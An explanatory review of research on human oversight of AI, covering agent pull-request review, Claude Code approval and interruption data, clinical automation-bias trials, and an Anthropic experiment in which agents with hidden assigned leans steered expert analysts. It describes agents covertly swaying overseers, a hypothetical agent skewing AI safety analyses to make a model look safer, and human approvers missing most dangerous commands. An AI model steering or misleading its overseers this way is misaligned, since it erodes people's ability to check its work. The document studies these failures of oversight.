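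Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen to nearly 14 percent, about the same as for human-written pull requests. They present this as the opposite of Yu and colleagues' result, although both could be true if people review more of the agents' changes but review each one less closely.

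Agarwal and colleagues report that for 40 percent of agents' pull requests, the developer who asked the agent for the change was the only person who examined it. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than human work depends on whether researchers count that developer as an independent reviewer or as the author.

The number of comments or rounds of review is similarly ambiguous, because a higher number could mean closer scrutiny or just more instructions to the agent. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that people who comment on an agent's pull request are often steering the agent rather than independently evaluating its code. That might help explain why people went through 11.8 percent more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code in the 278,790 review conversations analyzed in *Who Pays the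 Review Cost?* (2026).

Bodkin and colleagues examined public projects from AI developers and other organizations with notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. A few prolific users of AI may therefore account for much of the difference.

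### Approving and interrupting coding agents

A developer may have supervised an AI agent through dozens of steps before a reviewer sees the pull request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads files, edits code and runs commands. By default, it originally needed the user's approval for each edit or command, but users could let it approve its own actions.

According to Blockchain News, Anthropic's usage data from early 2026 showed that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used the tool for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the work the agent does in response to one instruction), compared with 5 percent for new users.

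Anthropic concluded in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that experienced users tend to stop reviewing each action and step in only when needed. Interruptions increase with experience, which fits a change in how users supervise the agent better than it fits growing trust alone. If users had only come to trust the agent more, they should interrupt it less often, because they would expect fewer problems.

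But the increase may be smaller than it looks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the agent took about five actions per instruction from a novice, compared with 12 for an expert. If new and experienced users differ in the same way, new users interrupt about once every 100 actions and experienced users about once every 133. This comparison is rough because the later analysis rated people's knowledge of the task, not their experience with the tool.

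Some of the rise in automatic approval may have little to do with trust or supervision. Users who become familiar with the tool may just be changing a default setting to suit their preferences, as Anthropic notes in text that The Greek Courier (2026) reprinted. People who found the agent unreliable are also less likely to reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group probably includes more people who trusted it from the start.

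People might lose little by giving up step-by-step approval if they were not checking the steps anyway. Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those commands are probably safe, so that figure alone is not worrying. But Anthropic also tested people on dangerous commands, and the website Hyrax reported the results. Testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. That rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 89 percent.

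If the testers approved safe commands at the usual rate of 97 percent, their approval gap (the share of right actions they approved minus the share of wrong ones) fell from about 0.14 early in a session to 0.02 later. This looks much more like fatigue than learned trust. The testers were already approving most of the dangerous commands before they had seen a run of 50 harmless ones, which would have given them some reason to expect the next to be harmless. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it was using the results to justify replacing manual approval with its classifier, but the difference between the people and the classifier is very large.

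The same people may be more attentive when there is more to decide. Hyrax reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. They may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they found an error, but they clearly don't approve plans automatically.

Experts also seem better than novices at dealing with trouble. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, people rated as experts in their task reached a verified success in 15 percent of the sessions that ran into difficulty, compared with 4 percent for novices. Part of that difference may come from how Anthropic rated expertise, which took into account whether the user tended to correct Claude. A verified success required evidence such as passing tests or the user's confirmation, so a session could still count as a success if it contained an error that both the tests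 and the user missed.

A user who waits for a warning sign can catch a failing test or an agent editing the wrong file. But they will probably miss a payment function that passes every test and charges some customers twice when their connection drops, leaving the mistake for whoever reviews the finished pull request. A user who reads each edit has at least a chance of spotting it.

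## Clinical experiments that compare novice and experienced doctors

Medical experiments can address two gaps in the debate and code-review evidence. Most judges in the debate experiments knew little about the subject, and the code-review records did not list the errors that reviewers missed. In medicine, a biopsy or a later scan often shows what a patient had, so researchers can count how many wrong AI suggestions a doctor accepts. Doctors also train in fixed stages, which makes it easy to compare beginners with specialists. However, researchers cannot assign experience at random, so senior doctors may differ from junior ones in confidence or attitude to AI as well as in skill.

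### Mammograms with planted wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next about a finding in the breast. The researchers chose a category to suggest for each image and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the AI look reliable, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

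| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Approval gap, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 80% | 20% | about 0 |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 0.06 |
| 5 very experienced | 82% | 46% | 0.28 |

The approval gaps are minimums because they count every incorrect rating as agreement with the AI, although some were probably separate mistakes.

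Experience clearly helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated how serious a finding was. Their measured bias in these cases was about three times that of the very experienced group.

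When the AI was right, all three groups did about equally well. In a hospital whose AI was right 95 percent of the time, the inexperienced radiologists would therefore be accurate about 77 percent of the time and the very experienced ones about 80 percent. Their overall accuracy would be similar even though they differed greatly in how many of the AI's errors they caught.

The radiologists' trust was partly reasonable, because the researchers had arranged the evidence to make the AI look better than it was. A system that is right 70 percent of the time, as this one was on the later images, has only about a 3 percent chance of getting ten in a row right.

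In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) warns against applying these percentages to real screening, because the AI made far more errors than systems in clinical use and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The very experienced group also had only five members, who gave a total of 60 ratings on mammograms with wrong suggestions. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the results can't separate the harm done by wrong suggestions from the benefit of right ones.

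### Experience when the evidence is easier to check

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 63 percent of readings without AI, but in only 23 percent with it. The share fell from 60 to 47 percent among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 percent among very experienced ones.

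Working alone, the inexperienced readers had done as well on these scans as the very experienced ones, so weaker reading skill doesn't seem to explain why the AI swayed them more. They may have been less sure of what they saw. But each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so this is a suggestion at most.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of ten radiology residents, who are doctors still training in the specialty. One group was in the first three years of training. The other was in the fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote 15 fictional cases, and two radiologists edited them and agreed on the correct answers. Each case described what the scans showed and gave an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Each case had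 two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with a badly wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one of them.

| Residents and task | Correct with a sound estimate | Correct with a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early, BI-RADS category | 57% | 39% |
| Early, next step for the patient | 77% | 45% |
| Advanced, BI-RADS category | 88% | 85% |
| Advanced, next step for the patient | 91% | 89% |

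The wrong estimates barely affected the advanced residents. Their odds of following one were about 91 percent lower than those of early residents (95 percent confidence interval, roughly 70 to 97 percent lower). Early residents did worst on cancer cases, where mistakes matter most. In those cases, they chose the right next step 92 percent of the time when given a sound estimate and 48 percent of the time when given a wrong one.

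Differences between the tasks probably explain much of why residents with four or five years of training resisted bad advice better than radiologists with 15 years of experience. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists had to interpret an image, and reasonable readers can disagree about what they see. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' cases stated the findings in words, and the wrong estimates differed from the sound ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. A resident who knew what the findings meant could see that a wrong estimate didn't fit them. The AI was also wrong in half the cases, so its record gave residents no good reason to trust it over the evidence.

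The residents' ratings of the AI support this explanation. On a five-point scale, advanced residents gave sound estimates a median confidence of 5 and wrong ones a median of 1, while early residents' medians were 4 and 3. The advanced residents were better at telling when to trust the AI, rather than less trusting of it in general.

### Cancers that the AI failed to mark

An AI can also mislead doctors by failing to flag a cancer. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service breast-screening program examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. These working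 screening readers made the same error of omission that Skitka had found in students using a simulated cockpit. The researchers deliberately chose an unusually large number of cases that the AI got wrong, so the study doesn't measure how often the AI normally misses a cancer.

Real screening has gone much better. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised the detection rate from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. If readers missed some cancers because the AI had not marked them, its help in finding others seems to have made up for it. The trial doesn't show, however, that readers would catch the errors of a worse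 system.

Doctors with years of experience before AI might also lose some of their ability to work without it. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of procedures. In the three months afterward, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of procedures done without AI. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could have caused some of the decline.

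### Physicians consulting language models

The AI systems in these imaging studies mostly marked a spot or gave a rating. A language model can also give reasons for a diagnosis, which may make a wrong answer more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received suggestions without errors. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three cases.

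Physicians who received the flawed suggestions had significantly lower scores for diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician. About 70 percent of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the errors do not seem to have deterred many of them. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group. The course may have reduced the effect of the flawed suggestions, but it did not eliminate it.

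Their response may have had little to do with AI in particular. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same wrong advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it lowered their accuracy about equally. If so, automation bias partly reflects how doctors take advice when they are unsure.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen qualified family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every conversation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only about half of them. This made it possible to separate the AI's influence from mistakes the doctors would have made anyway. When they saw the suggestions, their list of up to three diagnoses included the right one 75 percent of the time, compared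 with 62 percent when they didn't.

When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56 percent of the consultations where the doctor could see it and 39 percent of those where the doctor could not. The doctors who could not see it had made the same mistake independently. Without the hidden suggestions, a researcher might have counted all 56 percent as overreliance, when the AI's influence accounts for about 17 points. Even that difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from slightly lower odds of agreeing with the AI to about five times higher odds. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

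The 39 percent is a problem for oversight because doctors often made the same error as the AI, even when they had not seen its answer. A doctor's agreement was therefore weak evidence that the AI was right.

### Intensive-care physicians who improved on bad advice

Experienced doctors can also turn a wrong suggestion into something better. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied 228 physicians in the United States, 92 percent of whom had worked in intensive care for more than five years. The physicians chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The AI, which was not a language model, looked up 100 similar past patients and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among them.

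The AI's choices had looked better overall than the original doctors' choices on the records of 6,928 patients, but its advantage shrank or disappeared in several kinds of complex case. The experiment used six complex cases, and five specialists rated every possible treatment without seeing the AI's advice. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose a top-rated treatment 56 percent of the time. If they had always followed the AI, they would have done so only 32 percent of the time.

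These physicians chose the AI's recommended treatment in 27 percent of decisions, while physicians without AI chose the same treatment in 8 percent. The increase was not detectably smaller when the recommendation was poor, which suggests some uncritical acceptance. But many physicians accepted only part of a poor recommendation, for example by following its advice on fluids but choosing a different drug plan. These compromises were much more likely to be top-rated than treatments further from the AI's choice.

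Sivaraman and colleagues think the conflicting advice made physicians reconsider the case. One physician wrote that it felt "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision", though only seven participants said the AI had made them think harder. Unaided physicians chose a top-rated treatment 47 percent of the time. The rate was higher with the recommendation, but after correction for multiple comparisons, the difference could be due to chance.

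The form of the advice also mattered. Some physicians saw a list of treatments to avoid instead of a recommendation. When that list wrongly included a good treatment, they chose that treatment 4 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for unaided physicians. The study did not compare junior and senior physicians, so it shows that experienced doctors can improve on bad advice, but not that they do so because of their experience.

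### Good advice that changed little

Doctors can also benefit too little from an AI that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians, both residents and fully trained doctors, on complex written cases. All could use conventional reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Sánchez reports that the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. After adjustment, the difference with GPT-4 could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

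Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with them, which would be under-reliance. They also suggest that physicians may have asked the model poor questions and so never seen its best advice. The trial did not test either explanation. The difference matters for oversight because showing physicians GPT-4's full answer would solve the problem of poor questions but not under-reliance.

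Ignoring good advice probably does more harm now than it did then. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites studies in which language models outperformed physicians at diagnosis and also at gathering information, choosing tests and recommending treatment.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in two hospitals in western China that checked doctors' own records for signs of the AI's influence. Before patients saw a specialist, a chatbot interviewed them and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists, who spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations were 29 percent shorter when patients had used the chatbot alone than when they had not used it.

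Tao and colleagues then trained a program to distinguish the specialists' notes on patients with AI reports from their notes on patients without them. It did no better than chance. They also found no significant difference between the two groups in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments the specialists recorded. They take this as evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt what the AI wrote.

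The result is encouraging but doesn't rule out deference. The diagnosis in the AI's report agreed with the specialist's in two-thirds of cases and conflicted with it in at most 6 percent, with no diagnosis recorded in the rest. When a doctor and an AI usually agree, readers can't tell from the notes whether the doctor worked out the diagnosis or accepted the AI's. Tao and colleagues planted no errors that would reveal the difference. They also showed the reports on patients' phones to stop doctors from copying them, so software that puts an AI's draft directly into the record could have a different effect.

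Reviewers who did not know whether a diagnosis came from the AI or a specialist rated the AI's diagnoses at 4.5 out of 5 for quality and the specialists' at 2.5. If those ratings are fair, the specialists could have used more of the reports than they did. But short notes from a busy clinic may not include everything a doctor was thinking.

### How the same doctor can trust AI too much and too little

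These findings fit together if doctors rely on the AI when they feel unsure and on their own judgment when they feel confident. Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients and feels confident about 50 of them. The doctor ignores the AI for those 50 and is right about 40. For the other 50, the doctor accepts whatever the AI suggests. The AI is right 90 percent of the time in both groups, and its errors are independent of the doctor's.

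In the confident cases, the doctor makes ten mistakes, nine of them by rejecting correct advice. In the uncertain cases, the doctor accepts five wrong suggestions. The doctor is right about 85 patients in all, fewer than the AI's 90. Following a single rule has led the doctor to rely on the AI too little when confident and too much when uncertain.

Telling this doctor to trust the AI less would prevent some of the five errors but could add to the nine, and telling the doctor to trust it more would do the reverse. The doctor instead needs a better sense of when to be confident. If the doctor were right about 49 of the 50 confident cases, the same rule would give 94 correct diagnoses, more than the AI's total.

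Experience should help to the extent that it makes doctors' confidence more accurate, as it seems to have done for the advanced residents. If it only makes them more confident, they will reject more of the AI's errors but also more of its correct advice. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues note that senior clinicians sometimes dismiss a correct AI warning because it conflicts with an opinion they already hold.

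Doctors' confidence also depends on whether they form a judgment before seeing the AI's suggestion. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, describes a study in which physicians tended to use an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople were more likely to adopt it as their own. But physicians deferred noticeably more when they saw the AI's suggestion first, before they had an opinion to be confident in.

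### From short cases to stronger AI

In all the experiments with planted errors, other doctors already knew or had agreed on the right answer, so the most experienced participants had a good chance of recognizing a mistake. The inexperienced readers' results could be a better guide to how well a senior radiologist would oversee an AI that surpasses every specialist. The radiologist would still have a slight advantage over those readers, because she would know which further test might expose an error.

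These experiments could underestimate or overestimate how often doctors accept wrong suggestions in practice. Doctors who notice the AI's high error rate may become wary, and Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that they might accept a larger share of wrong suggestions from a more reliable AI. But participants rating fictional patients have less reason to be careful than a doctor whose patient may have cancer.

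The medical experiments also differ from some AI oversight in how much time people have. The sepsis physicians took a median of 106 seconds per decision and could not examine the patient or wait for another blood test, whereas someone who checks an AI's research may have days and can rerun the analysis. The medical results probably apply best to quick, repeated judgments, such as comparing a model's answers to produce training data or approving an agent's actions one by one.

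Sánchez offers a reason to expect more trouble with complex outputs. When an AI marks a spot on a scan, the doctor can easily check it by looking there. Checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This difference could explain why AI helped in the large screening trials but not in Goh and colleagues' experiment, although no trial has tested that explanation directly. Much of the work people hope to get from advanced AI is more like the written diagnosis.

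## Researchers working with an AI agent on judgment calls

The clinical experiments could count wrong suggestions because other doctors had agreed on the right answers. Research also involves choices with no right answer, such as which groups to compare. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) points out that these choices depend on the experience and values of whoever makes them. They are becoming a larger part of expert work because AI agents increasingly write the code and do the calculations.

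### A farm-advice program and a hidden coin flip

Herdagdelen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether experts still make these decisions themselves when they work with an agent. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what, to analyze data with Claude Code. The analysis took roughly an hour, and the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news article.

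A Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), describes the analysts' task. They worked for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. About 40 percent had signed up, and the board wanted to know whether to expand the service or end it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3 to 4 percent to be worth expanding, but the board had not defined productivity. To produce an estimate, the analysts had to make four choices, each between two defensible options.

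| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time on enrolled and other farms | Compare the farms directly and adjust for their differences |
| Whose gain to estimate | Enrolled farms | All members |
| How to average | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count more |

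Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points. Suppose the advice raised yield per hectare by 5 percent, but farms spent 3 percent more to get that increase. Yield per unit of cost would then have risen by only about 2 percent. An analyst who measured yield per hectare would recommend expanding the service, one who measured yield per unit of cost would recommend ending it, and neither would have made a mistake.

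For each of the four decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the analyst's agent would favor. Herdagdelen and colleagues call this preference the agent's lean. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for its assigned option. According to KIberblick, the agent was not allowed to misrepresent the data and had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know the agent had an assigned lean.

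### Measuring influence without a right answer

Suppose 100 analysts must choose between the two measures of yield, and 70 of them would choose yield per hectare on their own. Coin flips give 50 analysts an agent that favors yield per hectare and 50 an agent that favors yield per unit of cost. If the agents have no influence, about 35 analysts in each group will choose yield per hectare. About 35 analysts in the first group and 15 in the second will then agree with their agent, or 50 percent overall. The overall rate would be 50 percent regardless of how many analysts preferred yield per hectare to begin with.

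Now suppose that 47 of the 50 analysts (94 percent) choose yield per hectare when their agent favors it, but only 11 of 50 (22 percent) do when their agent favors the alternative. In all, 86 of the 100 analysts have followed their agent. Since a coin flip decided which agent each analyst got, the difference of 72 percentage points must come from the agents or from chance.

Herdagdelen and colleagues' actual results had the same averages. Across the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the option their agent favored 86 percent of the time. The agent's lean shifted their choices by 72 percentage points, far more than chance could explain.

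The 72 points are the better measure of influence. If nobody picked an option just to oppose the agent, the coin flip determined 72 percent of the decisions. In the other 28 percent, the analysts would have made the same choice whatever the agent favored, and about half of those choices matched the agent's by chance. Because this method needs no answer key, an organization could use it to test its own staff on real work, though it would have to give them agents with hidden instructions.

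### How the earlier choices shaped the recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its lean shifted recommendations by 17 points, which could be due to chance. Each analyst made four analytical choices but only one recommendation, so an effect on recommendations was harder to confirm. By that stage, the analysts also had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, which probably left the agent less room to sway them. The agent's lean also made analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but this too could be due to chance.

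However, the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues used only the agent's leans on those choices to predict whether an analyst would recommend expanding the service or ending it. The predictions were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. The 82 percent is imprecise because there were at most 50 recommendations to predict. Even so, the agent could apparently have influenced the final recommendation a great deal without ever mentioning it.

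KIberblick reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed with them. They were 53 percentage points less likely to switch when it agreed, which implies that they switched about 7 percent of the time in those cases. The 60 percent figure probably comes from only a couple of dozen cases. The agent stated its preference first on 77 percent of the 200 decisions, so the analysts had taken a side beforehand on at most about 46, and the agent would have disagreed with them on roughly half of those.

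KIberblick compares the agent's influence to anchoring, an effect that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. In anchoring, the first number or proposal that people hear shapes their later judgments. Many of the analysts probably had no opinion yet when the agent spoke, so it did not have to change their minds.

### Experience, stated expertise and trust

Experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report. The trial could have missed an effect of expertise, because all the analysts had passed a causal inference test and 90 percent rated themselves as proficient or expert, which left few less expert people for comparison. A sample of 50 could also miss a moderate difference between more and less experienced analysts.

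The analysts were also less senior than some news coverage suggested. Nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, according to KIberblick. 新智元 calls the group top experts and reports that 65 percent had a postgraduate degree or at least six years of experience.

Experience may well help less here than it did in radiology. An experienced radiologist can resist a wrong suggestion because something on the scan doesn't fit it, but the analysts heard a sound argument for a sound method, so they had no error to notice. Also, their expertise was in statistics, while choosing between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost depends partly on knowledge of farming. An agricultural economist might have started with firmer opinions.

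The 86 percent figure is for an agent instructed to advocate, so ordinary agents may have less influence. The trial also used a single task with synthetic data. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so they could in principle have adjusted it to early results. This matters little for an effect as large as 72 points, but it is another reason to be cautious about the smaller effects.

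### Whether the analysts deferred or the agent persuaded them

Herdagdelen and colleagues' results give some support to both explanations. KIberblick reports that analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives on 39 percent of decisions. That looks like deference, but it can't account for the whole result. Even if the analysts followed the agent on all of those decisions, they must also have followed it on at least 77 percent of the decisions where they did take a position or ask about alternatives.

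The agent's argument may have convinced them on some of those decisions. It could say, for example, that land is scarce and that yield per hectare shows how well farmers use it. An analyst who accepts this is responding to a good reason. But if the coin had landed the other way, the same analyst would have heard an equally good reason for measuring yield per unit of cost.

Herdagdelen and colleagues, quoted in KIberblick, attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. Judges in the consultancy experiments faced a similar problem when their only adviser left out decisive evidence.

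Researchers could separate deference from persuasion by having some agents state a preference without giving a reason. If analysts followed these preferences as often as ones that came with reasons, they would be deferring. If they followed them much less often, the arguments would probably explain most of the agents' influence.

### Influence that the analysts did not report

After the task, Herdagdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices. In their answers, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. According to KIberblick, 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

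Alex Imas, whom 新智元 describes as a Google DeepMind researcher, called the result a classic case of subconscious manipulation. That seems too strong. The agent argued openly, and the experimenters hid only where its preferences came from. People who justify a statistical method usually give reasons for it without naming the colleague who suggested it, so analysts who didn't mention the agent hadn't necessarily forgotten its role. Since the agent's direct effect on the recommendation was fairly small, many analysts may have been right to regard that last step as their own.

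The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately, unlike the airline pilots who "remembered" cues that had never appeared. But they could not know what they would have chosen if the agent had argued for the other side. KIberblick reports that none of them suspected the agent's position came from instructions. Those who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else, so a supervisor could not have picked out the most heavily influenced analysts by asking how sure they were.

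### Whether influence matters when both options are sound

IT之家 reports that 6 percent of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55 percent of those done without it. The analysts who used AI also finished faster, in a median of 65 minutes rather than 90. However, the group without AI had only 11 people, who had chosen to work that way and were less experienced than the others. AI may therefore explain only part of these differences.

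An agent's influence on choices between sound methods may seem a minor drawback if the agent prevents serious errors. Analysts who work alone also make some of these choices out of habit, and even a random choice between two sound methods yields a sound method.

But the cooperative might still have ended a service its members valued, or paid for one they didn't. Whether productivity should mean output per unit of land or per unit of money spent depends on what the members want. An analyst who thinks about the choice might ask the board, but one who accepts the agent's suggestion may never raise it. A data scientist in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) similarly says that an analysis can look sound while depending on choices its author barely considered.

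An agent pursuing a particular result could exploit this. Suppose AI safety researchers have to decide whether a model's answers show evasion or confusion, and both readings are defensible. An agent that always argued for confusion could make the model look safer without saying anything false, so a reviewer who checked the analysis for errors would find none.

Herdagdelen and colleagues did not test whether analysts would resist a bad option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues that tested whether people would do so in everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy. The 233 participants chose among one best option and three worse ones. Advisers with a hidden goal of promoting a worse option raised the odds that people preferred it by roughly five to eight times. In the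 financial decisions, 87 and 79 percent of participants still called the two kinds of misleading adviser helpful, compared with 97.5 percent for a neutral one. The participants were not selected for expertise, and people choosing a fitness tracker have less reason to be careful than an analyst whose name will be on a report. Still, the experiment shows that an adviser can seem helpful while leading people to worse choices.

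### When many teams use the same model

In the farm trial, different agents favored different options, so their influence partly canceled out across the 50 analysts. That probably wouldn't happen in ordinary use, since KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned lean chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs.

If unaided analysts are evenly split on each of the four analytical decisions and make each one independently, any particular combination of choices will appear in about 6 percent of analyses (1 in 16). If every agent favors the same combination and analysts follow it 86 percent of the time on each decision, that combination will appear in about 55 percent of analyses. This is probably an overestimate, since an agent not instructed to advocate would argue less forcefully for its preferences. But even a much weaker effect would make the analyses more alike.

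A board that hired ten teams might then see five or six of them run the same analysis and report similar results. It could reasonably conclude that the estimate didn't depend on the choice of method, even though few teams had tried the alternatives. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, including in AI safety reviews that are supposed to be independent. Hiring teams that use different companies' models would help only if those models tended to choose different methods.

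Scientific fields often adopt conventions because studies that use the same measure are easier to compare. Readers usually know about a convention, so they don't treat each study that follows it as independent support for it. But if readers don't know that an agent suggested the same method to every team, they may treat each team's use of the method as independent support for it.

### Experts who checked more and finished less

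In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed experts who questioned an agent much more actively. They asked 20 professionals at a large technology company to think aloud as they worked with GitHub Copilot. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. All 20 had 30 minutes for a task that the company had used to assess data science candidates, who originally had several days and no AI.

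Participants had to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to define a substitute. Ma and colleagues had confirmed that an agent working from the instructions alone defined it circularly. For example, an agent might label people who often work late as likely to leave, then train a model to predict that label from how often they work late. The model would look very accurate because it had relearned the definition. Data scientists call this error label leakage.

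Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, using the participants' own ratings of their data-science experience and skill.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran a complete analysis and produced example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average score for validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average score for understanding their own work | 51% | 22% |
| Built a model with label leakage and did not notice | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

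Four of the experts, but none of the novices, both critically reviewed the agent's work and steered its method. They completed only 16 percent of the required work on average, compared with 79 percent for the nine participants who reviewed the output superficially. One data scientist answered every question about the work correctly but had finished only an eighth of it. This participant tried to form an independent picture of the data, explaining, "If you start with the AI, you keep relying on it."

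Other experts delegated nearly everything, and three of the eight scored zero for understanding. One of them had handed the task to three additional agents and ran out of time before reviewing their work. Only two participants, both expert data scientists, noticed label leakage or deliberately avoided it.

The careful experts do not seem to have acted out of distrust of AI. People with more expertise tended to trust AI more, and seven of the eight experts were in the high-trust group. Among all participants, those who trusted AI more were also more confident in their results, but their results were no better.

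Some participants misjudged how involved they would be. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said, and none were more involved. Among the experts, three overstated their involvement and five understated it. The comparison is imperfect because participants had described their usual work, and this task was unfamiliar.

In a separate exercise without AI, participants reviewed a finished analysis with known flaws. Seventy percent noticed that it had wrongly excluded people who did not use the software under study, but nobody noticed that the text discussed a negative relationship when the correlations were practically zero. People can therefore miss errors in an impressive-looking analysis even without an AI agent influencing them.

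The differences between experts and novices are tentative because the sample was small and expertise was self-rated. The difference in validity is especially weak evidence that experts produced better work. The graders also started from scores proposed by an AI, and corrected 15 of 160. Most corrections concerned the validity of the models, where the AI had sometimes missed label leakage.

### How both findings can hold

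Ma and colleagues compared experts with people who knew much less about data science, but Herdagdelen and colleagues had no such group. Most of their analysts would probably have counted as experts in Ma and colleagues' study, so the farm trial could show little difference by experience even if experts in general scrutinize agents more than novices do.

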